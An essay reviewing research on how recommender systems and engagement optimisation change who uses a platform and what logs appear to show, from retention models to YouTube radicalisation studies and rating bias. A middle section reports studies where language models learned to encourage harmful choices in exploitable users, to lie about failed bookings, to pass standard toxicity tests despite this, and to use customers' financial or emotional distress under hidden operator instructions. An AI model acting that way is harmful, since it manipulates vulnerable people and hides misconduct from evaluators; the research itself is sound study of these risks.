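One of their examples has two groups of users, with tastes at -1 and +1, and a service that offers everyone the same thing, $\theta$. A user's error is the squared distance between $\theta$ and their taste, and a fraction $e^{-\text{error}}$ of each group stays. If the groups are the same size and receive the same number of newcomers, the best choice is $\theta = 0$, which gives everyone an error of 1.

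This balance is unstable, even though it looks fair. If one group gets slightly ahead, $\theta$ moves toward it, so more of its members stay and more of the others leave. The equation implies that a small gap between the groups grows by about 10% each round (a factor of $3/e$). Without retraining, the gap would shrink to 37% of its size each round, because most of the existing users leave and the newcomers are evenly split.

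The service's score improves as this happens. If the smaller group has a share $m$ of the users, the best $\theta$ gives an average error of $4m(1-m)$. This error is 1 when the groups are equal and 0.36 when the smaller group is 10% of users, and it approaches zero as that group's share does. The average taste moves from 0 to nearly one extreme, even though no individual's taste changes.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training a model to perform well on the least favorable mix of users among those similar to the current mix, which protects small groups without needing to know who belongs to them. They tested this with 1,000 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. The participants copied tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English using an autocomplete system, then said whether they would keep using it. In a simulation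 based on these answers, the method raised retention in the African-American English group from 0.7 to 0.85. The answers came from real people, but the departures were simulated, and participants copied a dialect that the researchers had assigned to them. The study is decent evidence that prediction quality affects whether people say they would stay, but weak evidence about how quickly a real group would disappear.

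A system can also influence who arrives. In Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, a platform shows each new visitor one option without knowing what the visitor likes. The chance that the next visitor likes option $a$ is proportional to

$$(S_a + \theta_a)^\alpha$$

where $S_a$ counts the option's past successes, $\theta_a$ is its initial popularity, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly satisfied users attract similar ones. If the sums in brackets are 90 for one option and 10 for another, the next visitor likes the first with probability 90% when $\alpha$ is 1, and about 99% when $\alpha$ is 2.

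An operator who already knew the most rewarding option could show it to everyone, and the population would shift entirely to people who like it. But the operator has to learn which option is best, and early mistakes can be permanent. Shah and colleagues prove that with a standard learning algorithm, the best option has a positive probability of never earning a reward. If a few early visitors dislike it, the algorithm shows it less, while rewards from other options bring in people who prefer those. The operator might then conclude from the logs that nobody wants the best option.

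The user base can become lopsided even if neither group starts with more users. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender in which each new user belongs to a group with a probability equal to that group's current share. This feedback loop alone can produce the imbalance.

These models have only one service, whereas people who leave a real platform often go to another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models several services, with groups of users moving toward whichever has the lowest error for them while each service retrains on its current users. Except in fragile special cases, each group uses only one service in the stable outcomes. The total error across all groups never rises during this process, so a minority that a single service would neglect may do better when there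 are several.

*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, reports a less encouraging result. It assumes that users also have a fixed loyalty to particular platforms, for example from habit or familiarity. If people follow this loyalty at least half the time, a service can end up with zero error on its own users and arbitrarily large error on the whole population, even when a single model could serve everyone well. The service can't learn to serve people it never sees, and they have no reason to switch to it.

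These results all follow from assumed behaviour, and they don't show how much of the change in any real platform's audience happened this way. But they show that a study can rule out preference change without ruling out an effect of the system.

### Treating some users differently

A chatbot can also raise its score without replacing or changing its users if it can tell which of them will reward bad behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on feedback from simulated users. In their main experiments, they started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly updated it using the simulated users' positive and negative ratings.

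In one setting, a user discussed a personal problem, such as being tempted by drugs, with a model playing a therapist. Another language model simulated the user's rating. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that they rated the model highly when it encouraged their harmful wishes. The other users did not reward such encouragement. The background text contained clues about which users were gameable, for example by implying that a user was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

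Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to respond appropriately to the others. It also did so when the text did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

The design leaves little room for either kind of shift. The researchers fixed the proportion of gameable users, so the model could not attract more of them or drive the others away. Each conversation was a single response to a situation prepared in advance, so no user stayed long enough to develop different preferences. The score rose because the model gave different answers to different people. Williams and colleagues say that gaming human feedback can be seen as a form of auto-induced distributional shift, but this result doesn't seem to fit the definition, since neither the users nor their preferences changed.

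Another of their settings is closer to changing the user. The simulated user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and later rates the conversation more highly if they have done it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, and more simulated users went ahead. The model influenced their choices, probably through their beliefs, but this doesn't show that their underlying preferences changed.

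Differential treatment is easy to miss in averages. If a model encourages harm in every conversation with the 2% of users who are gameable and in no others, its overall rate of encouraging harm is only 2%. Williams and colleagues found that the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

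Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but made the model look better on the tests. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In a travel-booking task, however, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings but led it to talk users out of booking instead.

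The main limitation is that Williams and colleagues decided which simulated users would reward harmful answers, much as Krueger and colleagues decided that exposure would change interests. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit a minority of such users if one exists, but not how large that minority is among real users, or whether its members' ratings would be consistent enough for a model to learn from. The models were also small by current standards, and the largest had 27 billion parameters.

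Companies train chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that went through 15 rounds of optimisation, with engagement rising over nine months. This doesn't show that the model exploited anyone, because higher engagement may mean the chatbot got better. Some developers try to avoid rewarding retention on its own. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) combines several measures of user behaviour for training, including signals of therapeutic progress.

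Later experiments support parts of the argument. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that optimising language models to win over simulated audiences brought small gains in performance along with sharp increases in deception and disinformation. This is evidence that optimising for approval can make a model behave worse, but it doesn't show that models learn to single out vulnerable people.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for such targeting directly in 15 models acting as customer-service assistants. The researchers first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. For example, one assistant always recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher until it was told to promote the voucher. It then used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

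To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." They then subtracted any difference that appeared without the instruction. Across nine open models, the assistants used the customer's situation as leverage more often when the customer was under financial strain (by 10.4 percentage points) or in emotional distress (by 6.7 points). The assistants exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who claimed to know more. Of the 15 models, 12 used distress or financial strain to promote the operator's choice, while GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted it.

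The customers' messages were scripted here too, and the targeting came from an operator's instruction. Jiang and colleagues therefore show that many recent models with a goal to pursue will treat vulnerable people differently, but they don't show that training on real users' feedback would give models such a goal.

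## If people choose the content, what does their drift toward it show?

Following the same people over time rules out turnover, but it doesn't show that the content changed them, because they chose much of it themselves. Suppose Ines starts watching partisan clips in March and scores higher on the questionnaire by December. The clips may have raised her interest. Or an approaching election may have been raising it since January, which led her to look for clips in March, and she would have scored just as high without them. The viewing comes before the higher score in both cases, so the order of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

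### Past viewing as a cause or as a sign

Economists face the same problem when they study events that tend to recur in the same people's lives, such as unemployment. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two reasons why people who have experienced an event are more likely to experience it again. The experience may change them, which he calls *true state dependence*. Or they may differ from other people in some lasting, unmeasured way that made them prone to the event both times. He calls this *spurious state dependence*, because the past experience is then only a sign of the unmeasured difference.

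Suppose 500 of 1,000 viewers watch a partisan clip in week 1. In one version of events, half of the 1,000 always have an 80% chance of watching in a given week, and the other half always have a 20% chance. The 500 who watch in week 1 are then 400 people from the first half and 100 from the second, and 340 of them (68%) watch again in week 2. Of the 500 who skipped week 1, only 160 (32%) watch in week 2. This gap looks like an effect of watching, even though each person's chance of watching stayed the same.

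In a second version, all the viewers start identical, with a 50% chance of watching. Watching a clip sets a person's chance of watching the next week at 68%, and skipping it sets that chance at 32%. The totals for the first two weeks are the same as before, but watching now affects what people do next.

Observing a third week distinguishes these two versions, because the order of events matters only in the second. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* credits Bates and Neyman (1951) with showing that this kind of individual history is needed to tell them apart. Earlier researchers had tried to find out whether accidents make people accident-prone using only each person's total number of accidents.

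In a third version, even a complete history isn't enough to tell selection from preference change. Each week a viewer is either interested in politics or not, and watches only when interested. News and conversations with friends give everyone a 32% chance of switching between the two before the next week, whatever they watched.

| Recent history | Steady differences | Watching changes viewers | Interest changes by itself |
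|---|---|---|---|
| Watched last week | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Skipped last week | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Watched, then skipped | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped, then watched | 50% | 68% | 68% |

Each figure is the chance of watching in the following week. The last two columns would stay identical however many weeks of data we collected. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to change what people watch for a reason unrelated to their interest, for example by hiding clips from a random half of the viewers. Hiding the clips would reduce later viewing if watching changes people, but not if interest changes by itself.

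True state dependence in viewing can also occur without a change in preference. After Ines watches a clip, the recommender may show her more like it, or she may subscribe to the channel and see its new videos first. Her past viewing then affects her later viewing even if she likes such clips no more than before.

### Do YouTube viewers move toward extreme channels?

YouTube is the most studied case. Critics have claimed since at least 2018 that its recommendations lead viewers down a "rabbit hole", from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones. Testing this claim requires evidence that viewers move toward extreme videos and evidence about why they do.

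Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for this drift in 72 million comments on 349 channels. They compared large media channels with three groups they considered increasingly extreme. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects. The "Alt-lite" consists of right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but often flirt with white supremacist ideas. The "Alt-right" consists of channels close to open white nationalism. The researchers identified accounts that had commented only on the milder groups in a given period, then checked whether they later commented on Alt-right videos.

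Around 40% of the accounts that commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in some earlier period. At most 6% had started out commenting only on the media channels. Of the accounts that commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017, about 12% commented on at least one Alt-right video in 2018, compared with about 5% of those that had commented only on media channels.

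The 12% is a share of only the accounts that the researchers could still track a year later. Of the roughly 1.25 million accounts in the starting group, somewhat more than 60,000, or about 5%, went on to comment on Alt-right videos. The 12% excludes accounts that had stopped commenting on any of these channels, much as the studies of comment length exclude people who quit Reddit.

Since these are the same accounts at two dates, the Alt-right's audience didn't grow only because new people joined YouTube. The comments also seem to reflect approval, as only 5 of 900 randomly chosen ones criticised the video. But these viewers' opinions may already have been changing, or may never have changed at all. Alt-right channels had published only a little over 20% of their videos before 2016, while Alt-lite and media channels had published nearly 40% of theirs. Someone who would have liked white nationalist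 videos all along had few to comment on in 2014, and would look like a convert if they started commenting when more appeared.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their work offers little insight into why the movement happens. They simulated a viewer who follows recommendations at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, this viewer reached an Alt-right channel within five steps about 4% of the time by following recommended channels, but only about 0.05% of the time by following recommended videos. The simulation used recommendations shown to logged-out users, which may differ a lot from what a regular viewer of Alt-lite channels would have seen.

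### What people watched, and how they got there

Most viewers never comment, so browsing records give a fuller picture. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used records from 309,813 Americans who had agreed to let a research company log their desktop browsing between 2016 and 2019. For each month, the researchers grouped viewers of political channels by the kind of channel they watched most. Besides the usual categories from far left to far right, they had an "anti-woke" category for channels defined by opposition to progressive social movements, which covers much of the Intellectual Dark Web.

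People mostly stayed in the same group from one month to the next. In an average month, about 2% of the anti-woke group moved to the far right, while about 6% of the far-right group moved the other way. This doesn't fit a one-way path to the far right. However, the anti-woke group grew considerably larger than the far-right group, so the numbers of people moving in each direction may have been closer than the percentages were.

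The far-right group made up about 0.05% of users and shrank slightly after the end of 2016. Even so, far-right videos' share of viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. Unless other people began watching them occasionally, this growth came from heavier viewing by a small audience.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues then looked for signs that recommendations were responsible. If they were, far-right videos should become more common as a viewing session goes on, since the recommender has had more chances to suggest them. The researchers found no such increase in sessions of 20 or more videos, and far-right videos made up a smaller share of longer sessions. This is good evidence against a typical viewer going from centrist to far-right videos in a single evening. It is much weaker evidence against a change that takes months. Also, 80% of sessions contained only one video, so they could not show an increase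 within a session.

They also recorded the page each person had visited just before a far-right video. It was another YouTube video in 36% of cases, an outside website in 41%, the YouTube homepage in 8% and a search in 6%. Because the homepage also displays recommendations, they could have led to as many as 44% of these views, or more if some videos started from background tabs.

Even so, a click on a recommendation doesn't mean the recommendation caused the viewing. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer looking at winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat. If the customer was going to search for a hat next, the recommendation only saved some typing. Counting clicks can also miss some of the effect of recommendations, since a viewer who now searches for a channel by name may first have heard of it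 through a recommendation.

The finding about other websites is also ambiguous. Members of the far-right group on YouTube were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues plausibly interpret this as a sign that people bring their preferences to YouTube, but if YouTube had changed what someone wanted, we would also expect that person to read different news sites.

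One of their analyses matched people who had watched at least four far-right videos in one session for the first time with similar people who had never watched more than one in a session. Afterwards, daily viewing of far-right videos increased by about 31 seconds more in the first group than in the second. The burst of videos might have caused this difference, but people whose interest had just increased would also be the ones to watch four in one session. The researchers say the result should not be read as causal.

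### Viewers who already held the attitudes

If people's attitudes lead them to extreme channels, measuring those attitudes beforehand should help predict who watches. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. For 851 of them, the researchers also had answers from a 2018 survey on racial resentment and hostile sexism, such as the view that women who lose to men in fair competition complain of discrimination. Their browser extension captured the recommendations on each video page as well as what people watched.

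Only 15% of participants watched any video from an "alternative" channel, a category that overlaps with the Alt-lite and the Intellectual Dark Web, and 6% watched any from an extremist channel. 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels. Participants' hostile sexism scores from 2018 strongly predicted how long they spent on these channels. With other characteristics held at typical values, the researchers' model predicts 0.4 minutes a week for someone with the lowest score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest.

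People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of such channels, and the equivalent figure for extremist channels was 85%. About half of the views of both kinds came directly after a page outside YouTube, which is not much more than the 41% for ordinary channels.

Chen and colleagues counted a "rabbit hole" whenever someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and made up 0.01% of all video visits. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds.

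Videos watched in 2020 can't have caused answers given in 2018. But people had been using YouTube for years before 2018, and Chen and colleagues point out that earlier recommendations may have introduced some of them to these channels and increased their resentment. They make no causal claim. Someone who found a channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would appear in 2020 as a dedicated viewer who needed no recommendation. YouTube also changed its system in 2019 to recommend less "borderline" content, so the recommender in the study may have been milder than the one people had worried about.

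Participants' positions relative to one another were fairly stable over the two years between the surveys, with a correlation of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism. However, the correlation for resentment would be just as high if everyone had become more resentful by the same amount.

The study has its own selection problem, because participants had to install software that tracked them. Even after weighting, 19% of those who installed it had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, compared with 33% of the full survey sample. The viewers who matter most here may have been more likely to decline.

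### Bots that copy a viewer's history

None of these studies shows what a particular viewer would have watched if she had relied on recommendations alone. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to find out with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). For each of 125 real viewing histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one took the top suggestion beside each video, one took a random suggestion from the same list, and one took a random suggestion from the homepage.

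The bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real person did. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones. In the researchers' statistical model, the baseline gap was between 0.016 and 0.047, depending on which recommendations the bot followed, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08.

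In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to a moderate viewer's history. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the list beside the video after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. The recommender adapted fairly quickly when a viewer's behaviour changed, at least in early 2023, when the researchers ran the bots. The results apply only to desktop viewing after the 2019 changes, and the bots watched months' worth of videos in two or three days.

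This study gives the best evidence of the four about what the recommender does. It makes it unlikely that YouTube was, on average, suggesting more extreme videos than its far-right viewers were already choosing. But the bots have no preferences to change, so using them isolates the algorithm's choices and leaves out any effect that watching 60 far-right videos might have on a person.

For this reason, Hosseinmardi and colleagues go too far in interpreting the bursts of far-right viewing. After a burst, real people watched more partisan videos than bots that followed the recommendations. The researchers conclude that bursts predict later viewing because they signal a change in the person's preferences, not because the recommender starts suggesting more of the same. The claim about the recommender is well supported, but the burst could have caused the change in preference as well as signalling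 it, and the bots would behave the same way in either case.

A similar problem affects what the study calls "preference", the gap between the real person's viewing and the bot's. The real person had been using YouTube with its recommender for months or years, so her choices may already reflect its influence. The study also compares following only recommendations with using YouTube as people normally do. No bot used a version of YouTube without recommendations.

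### Why adjusting for differences can fail

Researchers who can't control what people see often try to compare people who are alike in every respect they can measure. The first analysis of bursts did this by matching people on demographics and past viewing. It's hard to check whether such adjustments work, because the correct answer is usually unknown.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, could check this because Twitter had already run experiments on four of its features. In each experiment, a randomly chosen control group never had the feature. A treatment group had it by default, and between 1% and 10% of its members switched it off. Comparing the two whole groups gives a reliable estimate of the feature's effect on those who kept it. Milli and colleagues then ignored the control group and compared people who kept the feature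 with people who switched it off, as an outside researcher might have to.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose that 95% of users keep a personalised timeline and spend 20 minutes a day on Twitter, but would spend 18 without the timeline. The other 5% switch it off and spend 40 minutes a day. The treatment group then averages 21 minutes and the control group 19.1. Dividing the difference of 1.9 by the 95% who kept the timeline gives its true effect of 2 extra minutes. But comparing those who kept it with those who didn't makes it appear to reduce use by 20 minutes.

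The real results had the same pattern. In the experiments, personalised push notifications, personalised emails and the personalised timeline all increased the time people spent on Twitter, but the comparison based on users' own choices indicated that all three decreased it. For the fourth feature, a filter that hides low-quality notifications, the outcome was how often people blocked strangers who mentioned them. The comparison gave the right direction for this effect, but its estimates were 2.5 to 5 times too large.

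Statistical adjustment didn't fix this. Milli and colleagues tried three standard methods, using up to twelve characteristics such as account age, number of followers and several privacy settings. One method gave some users more weight to make the two groups look alike. This worked for almost all of the characteristics, yet the estimates were still badly wrong. Each comparison involved millions of users, but a larger sample can't remove this kind of error.

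The likely reason is that people switched features off because of something the twelve characteristics didn't capture. For example, a user who prefers posts in date order is more likely to turn the personalised timeline off, and may then enjoy Twitter more and spend more time there. In that case, her preference is a confounder. Milli and colleagues also can't rule out that the people who switched features off were "power users", who use Twitter heavily for other reasons and know its settings well.

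They call the underlying difficulty a "Catch-22". One reason to give people control over their settings is that nobody has an adequate model of what each person prefers. But to draw causal conclusions from people's choices, researchers usually have to measure everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, which requires roughly the model they lack. Some designs avoid confounding without these measurements, for example by using a rule or an accident that changes exposure for reasons unrelated to preference.

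These four comparisons concern time and blocking rather than preferences, and the people who change default settings are an unusual minority, so we can infer little about YouTube from the size of the errors. But studies of preference change probably have a harder version of the problem, because the confounder is what they are trying to explain. An earlier survey helps by measuring how much Ines liked partisan clips in January, but it can't show whether her interest was already growing. Two viewers with the same January score may have had interests that were changing in different directions.

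### When selection and influence reinforce each other

The YouTube studies give good reason to think that many viewers of extreme channels already had some interest in them. The videos could still have had a substantial effect on these viewers, because someone can seek out a video that suits her existing interests and then want more of the same after watching it.

Suppose each extra point of interest leads Ines to watch $a$ more hours of partisan clips a week, and each extra hour raises her interest by $b$ points. If an election raises her interest by one point, she watches more, which raises her interest further, and so on. As long as $ab$ is less than 1, her total increase is

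$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-ab}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, her interest rises by 1.25 points, of which the clips induced 0.25. If $b$ is 1.6 instead, it rises by 5 points, of which the clips induced 4. In both cases, Ines was interested before she watched, looked for the clips herself and might well have subscribed. Evidence that interest came first would look much the same whether the clips had a small effect or a very large one.

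The platform can add to this. Chen and colleagues found that subscribers to alternative channels made up 6% of participants but received 53% of all recommendations for such channels. People choose to subscribe, but subscribing also changes what they see later. In the model, this would increase $a$, because the same interest would lead to more viewing.

In a more recent study, *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for causes they believed in. They also measured what participants watched between the surveys. Among those with enough recorded viewing, they compared 52 people who had become more extreme with 286 who had not changed much. The first group's videos contained 6.8%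 more angry language and 13% more language of grievance.

The amount of anger in the first group's videos fell by about 30% over the year, while it rose by 11% in the second group's. That would be odd if angry videos were steadily making people more extreme, though earlier viewing might have had a delayed effect. Some of the 52 may not have changed at all. Each person answered questions on two issues, and the researchers used whichever answer had moved further toward extremism. If both answers were equally likely to go up or down by one point at random, the larger change would still average half a point upward, close to the survey's average shift of 0.47.

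Chandio and Nithyanand also tested whether the videos that channels published predicted what people watched over the following days, and vice versa. In the group that became more extreme, anger in published videos predicted anger in watched videos three days later, and the reverse was also true. They interpret this as a possible feedback loop, in which audiences respond to angry videos and channels respond to their audiences. But the test shows only which series tends to move first, and both could be reacting to events such as the invasion of Ukraine. Six of their 24 tests were statistically significant, and they reported the delay that gave the strongest result each time, so a few of the six may be due to chance. The loop is plausible, but this is fairly weak evidence for it.

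Likewise, even if an experiment established that partisan clips raise interest in partisan clips, most viewers might still have started watching because of interests they already had. Researchers can estimate $b$ only by varying what people see independently of what they want, as randomised feed trials do. That estimate may not apply to people who would have sought the clips out, so some trials combine random assignment with a choice of what to watch.

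## Why can clicks and ratings on a platform not settle the question?

A recommender uses people's past clicks to estimate what they want and decide what to show them. They can only click on what it shows, and those clicks go into the next estimate, so the platform's records partly reflect its own earlier decisions. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) ask how one would check whether a food app causes unhealthy eating or merely reflects its users' interests. They note that this is hard to answer from usage records, because the records depend on both the recommender and the users' preferences, which nobody observes.

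### A feed that changes while tastes stay fixed

Suppose Ines's feed shows her 100 items a day, half news and half cooking, and she clicks on 10% of each, which makes five clicks on news and five on cooking. The app then raises news to 90% of the feed, perhaps because an election is coming. She still clicks on 10% of each, so she now makes nine clicks on news and one on cooking. News has gone from 50% to 90% of her clicks, though her tastes haven't changed.

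An app that infers Ines's interests from these clicks will estimate that she wants a feed with 90% news, and her clicks on that feed will match the estimate. The imbalance can start by chance. Suppose the app divides each day's feed according to the previous day's clicks, and one day Ines happens to click on six news items and four recipes. The next feed is 60% news, and her expected clicks are again six and four, so the feed has no tendency to return to an even split. Further chance variation moves the news share up or down until one of the two subjects disappears. With about ten clicks a day, this would take around two weeks on average. Real recommenders use much longer histories, which slows the drift.

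An obvious correction is to divide clicks by impressions, the number of times the app displayed an item. This works in the example so far, where Ines's click rate on news stays at 10%, but it fails once the app gets better at choosing which news to show. Suppose Ines always clicks on 16% of election stories and 4% of other news. If half of the original 50 news items were election stories, she clicked on four of those and one of the others, or 10% overall. If 75 of the later 90 items are election stories, she makes 12.6 clicks on average, and her click rate rises to 14%.

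| | News shown | Clicks on news | Cooking shown | Clicks on cooking | News share of clicks | Click rate on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| More news, same mix of stories | 90 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| More news, better-matched stories | 90 | 12.6 | 10 | 1 | 92.6% | 14% |

An analyst who calculated a separate rate for election stories would find 16% both times. But a recommender picks individual items, and it may use the headline, the author and the time of day, among other things. The analyst's categories would have to capture every aspect of the match between Ines and the item that influenced the recommender's choice.

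### What a few random slots would add

The app could instead fill five of the 100 slots at random from the whole catalogue. Half the news in these slots would be election stories at both dates, so if her tastes were fixed, her click rate on it would stay at 10% while her rate in the other slots rose to 14%. If her rate in the random slots also rose, something about her response to news would have changed.

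This takes a long time to measure for a single person. In a month, Ines would see about 75 news items in the random slots. The difference between a 10% and a 14% click rate would then be three clicks, which is about as much variation as one would expect from chance. With 10,000 users, the same month would give 750,000 news items and a difference of 30,000 clicks.

Random slots can show that people respond differently, but not whether the feed caused this. The catalogue may have changed, so that a random news item in December is better than one in January. The rest of the feed may also affect how people respond to the random items, since a recipe looks more inviting after 90 news stories than after 50. The slots also give no information about people who have left the platform.

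Adding random items can also alter the preferences it is meant to measure. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which users' preferences shift toward what is recommended, while the algorithm treats those preferences as fixed. The balance between trying new items and repeating successful ones strongly affects where preferences end up, and algorithms that mostly repeat their successes can polarise users. Under certain conditions the algorithm still learns what its users want, so accurate predictions are not evidence that users' preferences stayed the same.

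### People rate what they chose to hear

Although ratings seem more informative than clicks because they state an opinion, a platform has them only for the items that people encountered and decided to rate. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) measured the effect of this selection in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, using LaunchCast, a Yahoo! radio service whose listeners could rate songs to influence what their own station played.

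In August and September 2006, the researchers asked each participant to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. They compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the participants had already given in normal use. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both in the study and in normal use, and the two ratings agreed well, so the difference wasn't simply due to people rating more harshly in the study.

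Marlin and colleagues used data from 400 of the listeners to estimate the probability that LaunchCast had a person's rating of a song, given what that rating would be. It was 1.4% for a one-star song, 1.1% for two stars, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. A listener who would give each number of stars to 200 of the 1,000 songs has a true average of 3. With these probabilities, LaunchCast would have about 68 of his ratings, averaging 4.4. If the service then halved his chance of hearing and rating songs he would give three stars or fewer, the average would rise to about 4.6 without any change in his taste.

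Most participants (94%) also said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. If these reports are roughly right, reluctance to rate bad songs cannot explain why five-star songs were 16 times as likely as one-star songs to have a rating. Most of that difference probably came from which songs people heard.

The 4,000 random ratings improved predictions in a way that the roughly 218,000 ordinary ratings could not. A model that ignored the selection mispredicted ratings of random songs by an average of 1.21 stars. When Marlin and colleagues gave a similar model the probabilities they had estimated from the 400 listeners, the error fell to 0.71. But when the model had to adjust those probabilities itself using ordinary ratings, it did much worse and tended to assume that almost every missing rating was two stars.

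### Ratings move toward the number on the screen

Many sites display a predicted rating beside each item, which can affect the rating the user then gives. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) found this effect on the film site MovieLens. According to lecture slides from the University of Michigan, the study also found that when users rated films a second time, their ratings were consistent with the first about 60% of the time, and more often if the screen displayed an accurate prediction. A changed rating is therefore fairly weak evidence of a changed preference, and displaying predictions can make preferences look more stable than they are.

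*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's ratings to move toward the rating a system shows them. In two of the experiments, participants watched television programmes and rated them immediately afterwards. Their ratings shifted toward the displayed rating, and over the range tested, the shift was proportional to how much that rating had been distorted. The shift also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the displayed rating as information about the programme.

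If $t$ is the rating someone would give without seeing a number, $d$ is the displayed rating and $k$ is the strength of the pull, a linear effect has the form

$$r = t + k(d - t)$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.3 and Ines would rate a programme 3. She gives it 3 when the site displays 3, but 3.45 when it later displays 4.5, and the site records the increase as a greater liking for such programmes. That rating then affects what the site predicts for her and for others. *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* (2022), a later review, calls this unintended link between recommendations and ratings "preference pollution".

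*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* proposes an algorithm that adjusts the affected ratings afterwards. To undo the pull in the formula above, a site would need a good estimate of $k$ and a record of what each person saw. Even then, the correction treats the anchored part of the rating as an error. If the high number made Ines pay closer attention and enjoy the programme more, the extra 0.45 would be a real difference in her experience. The rating alone doesn't show whether this happened.

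### Choices that follow what people know

People may also change their choices because they have learned about the options. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulates users whose tastes never change. Each item has a fixed value to each user, who discovers it only by trying the item. Trying one item also changes what the user expects from similar ones.

In the simplest example, four items are arranged in a circle, so item 0 has items 1 and 3 as neighbours and item 2 opposite. The user at first expects a value of 0 from every item. She tries item 0 and gets 0.5. She now expects 0.25 from each neighbour but only 0.125 from the item opposite, so she tries a neighbour next.

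Users in the model may also dislike uncertainty. They value an item at

$$\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ is the value they expect, $\sigma^2$ is the variance (how unsure they are) and $\gamma$ is their aversion to risk. After the user has tried item 0, the variance is 0.75 for its neighbours and about 0.94 for the item opposite, so caution also favours the neighbours. If $\gamma$ is above about 1.33, she will choose a neighbour even if item 0 was worth -0.5 to her. She knows that the neighbour will probably be a little disappointing, but she is less sure about the alternative.

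In a simulation by Aridor and colleagues, users choose from a narrower range over time even without a recommender. When a recommender gives them information about what items are worth, individuals explore more widely but become more similar to one another. An analyst with only the logs could mistake either pattern for a change in taste. The simulation doesn't measure how much of the narrowing on a real platform comes from learning, but it gives a good reason to collect data on what users expect from items, as the researchers recommend.

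### Clicks as instructions

Once people notice that a feed responds to their clicks, they can click to influence it. Suppose Ines opens one celebrity story and then finds celebrities all over her feed for a week. She may stop opening such stories even though she enjoys one now and then. To see more recipes, she may also press "like" on ones she doesn't intend to read. The logs would make her look less interested in celebrities and more interested in cooking, even though her preferences had not changed.

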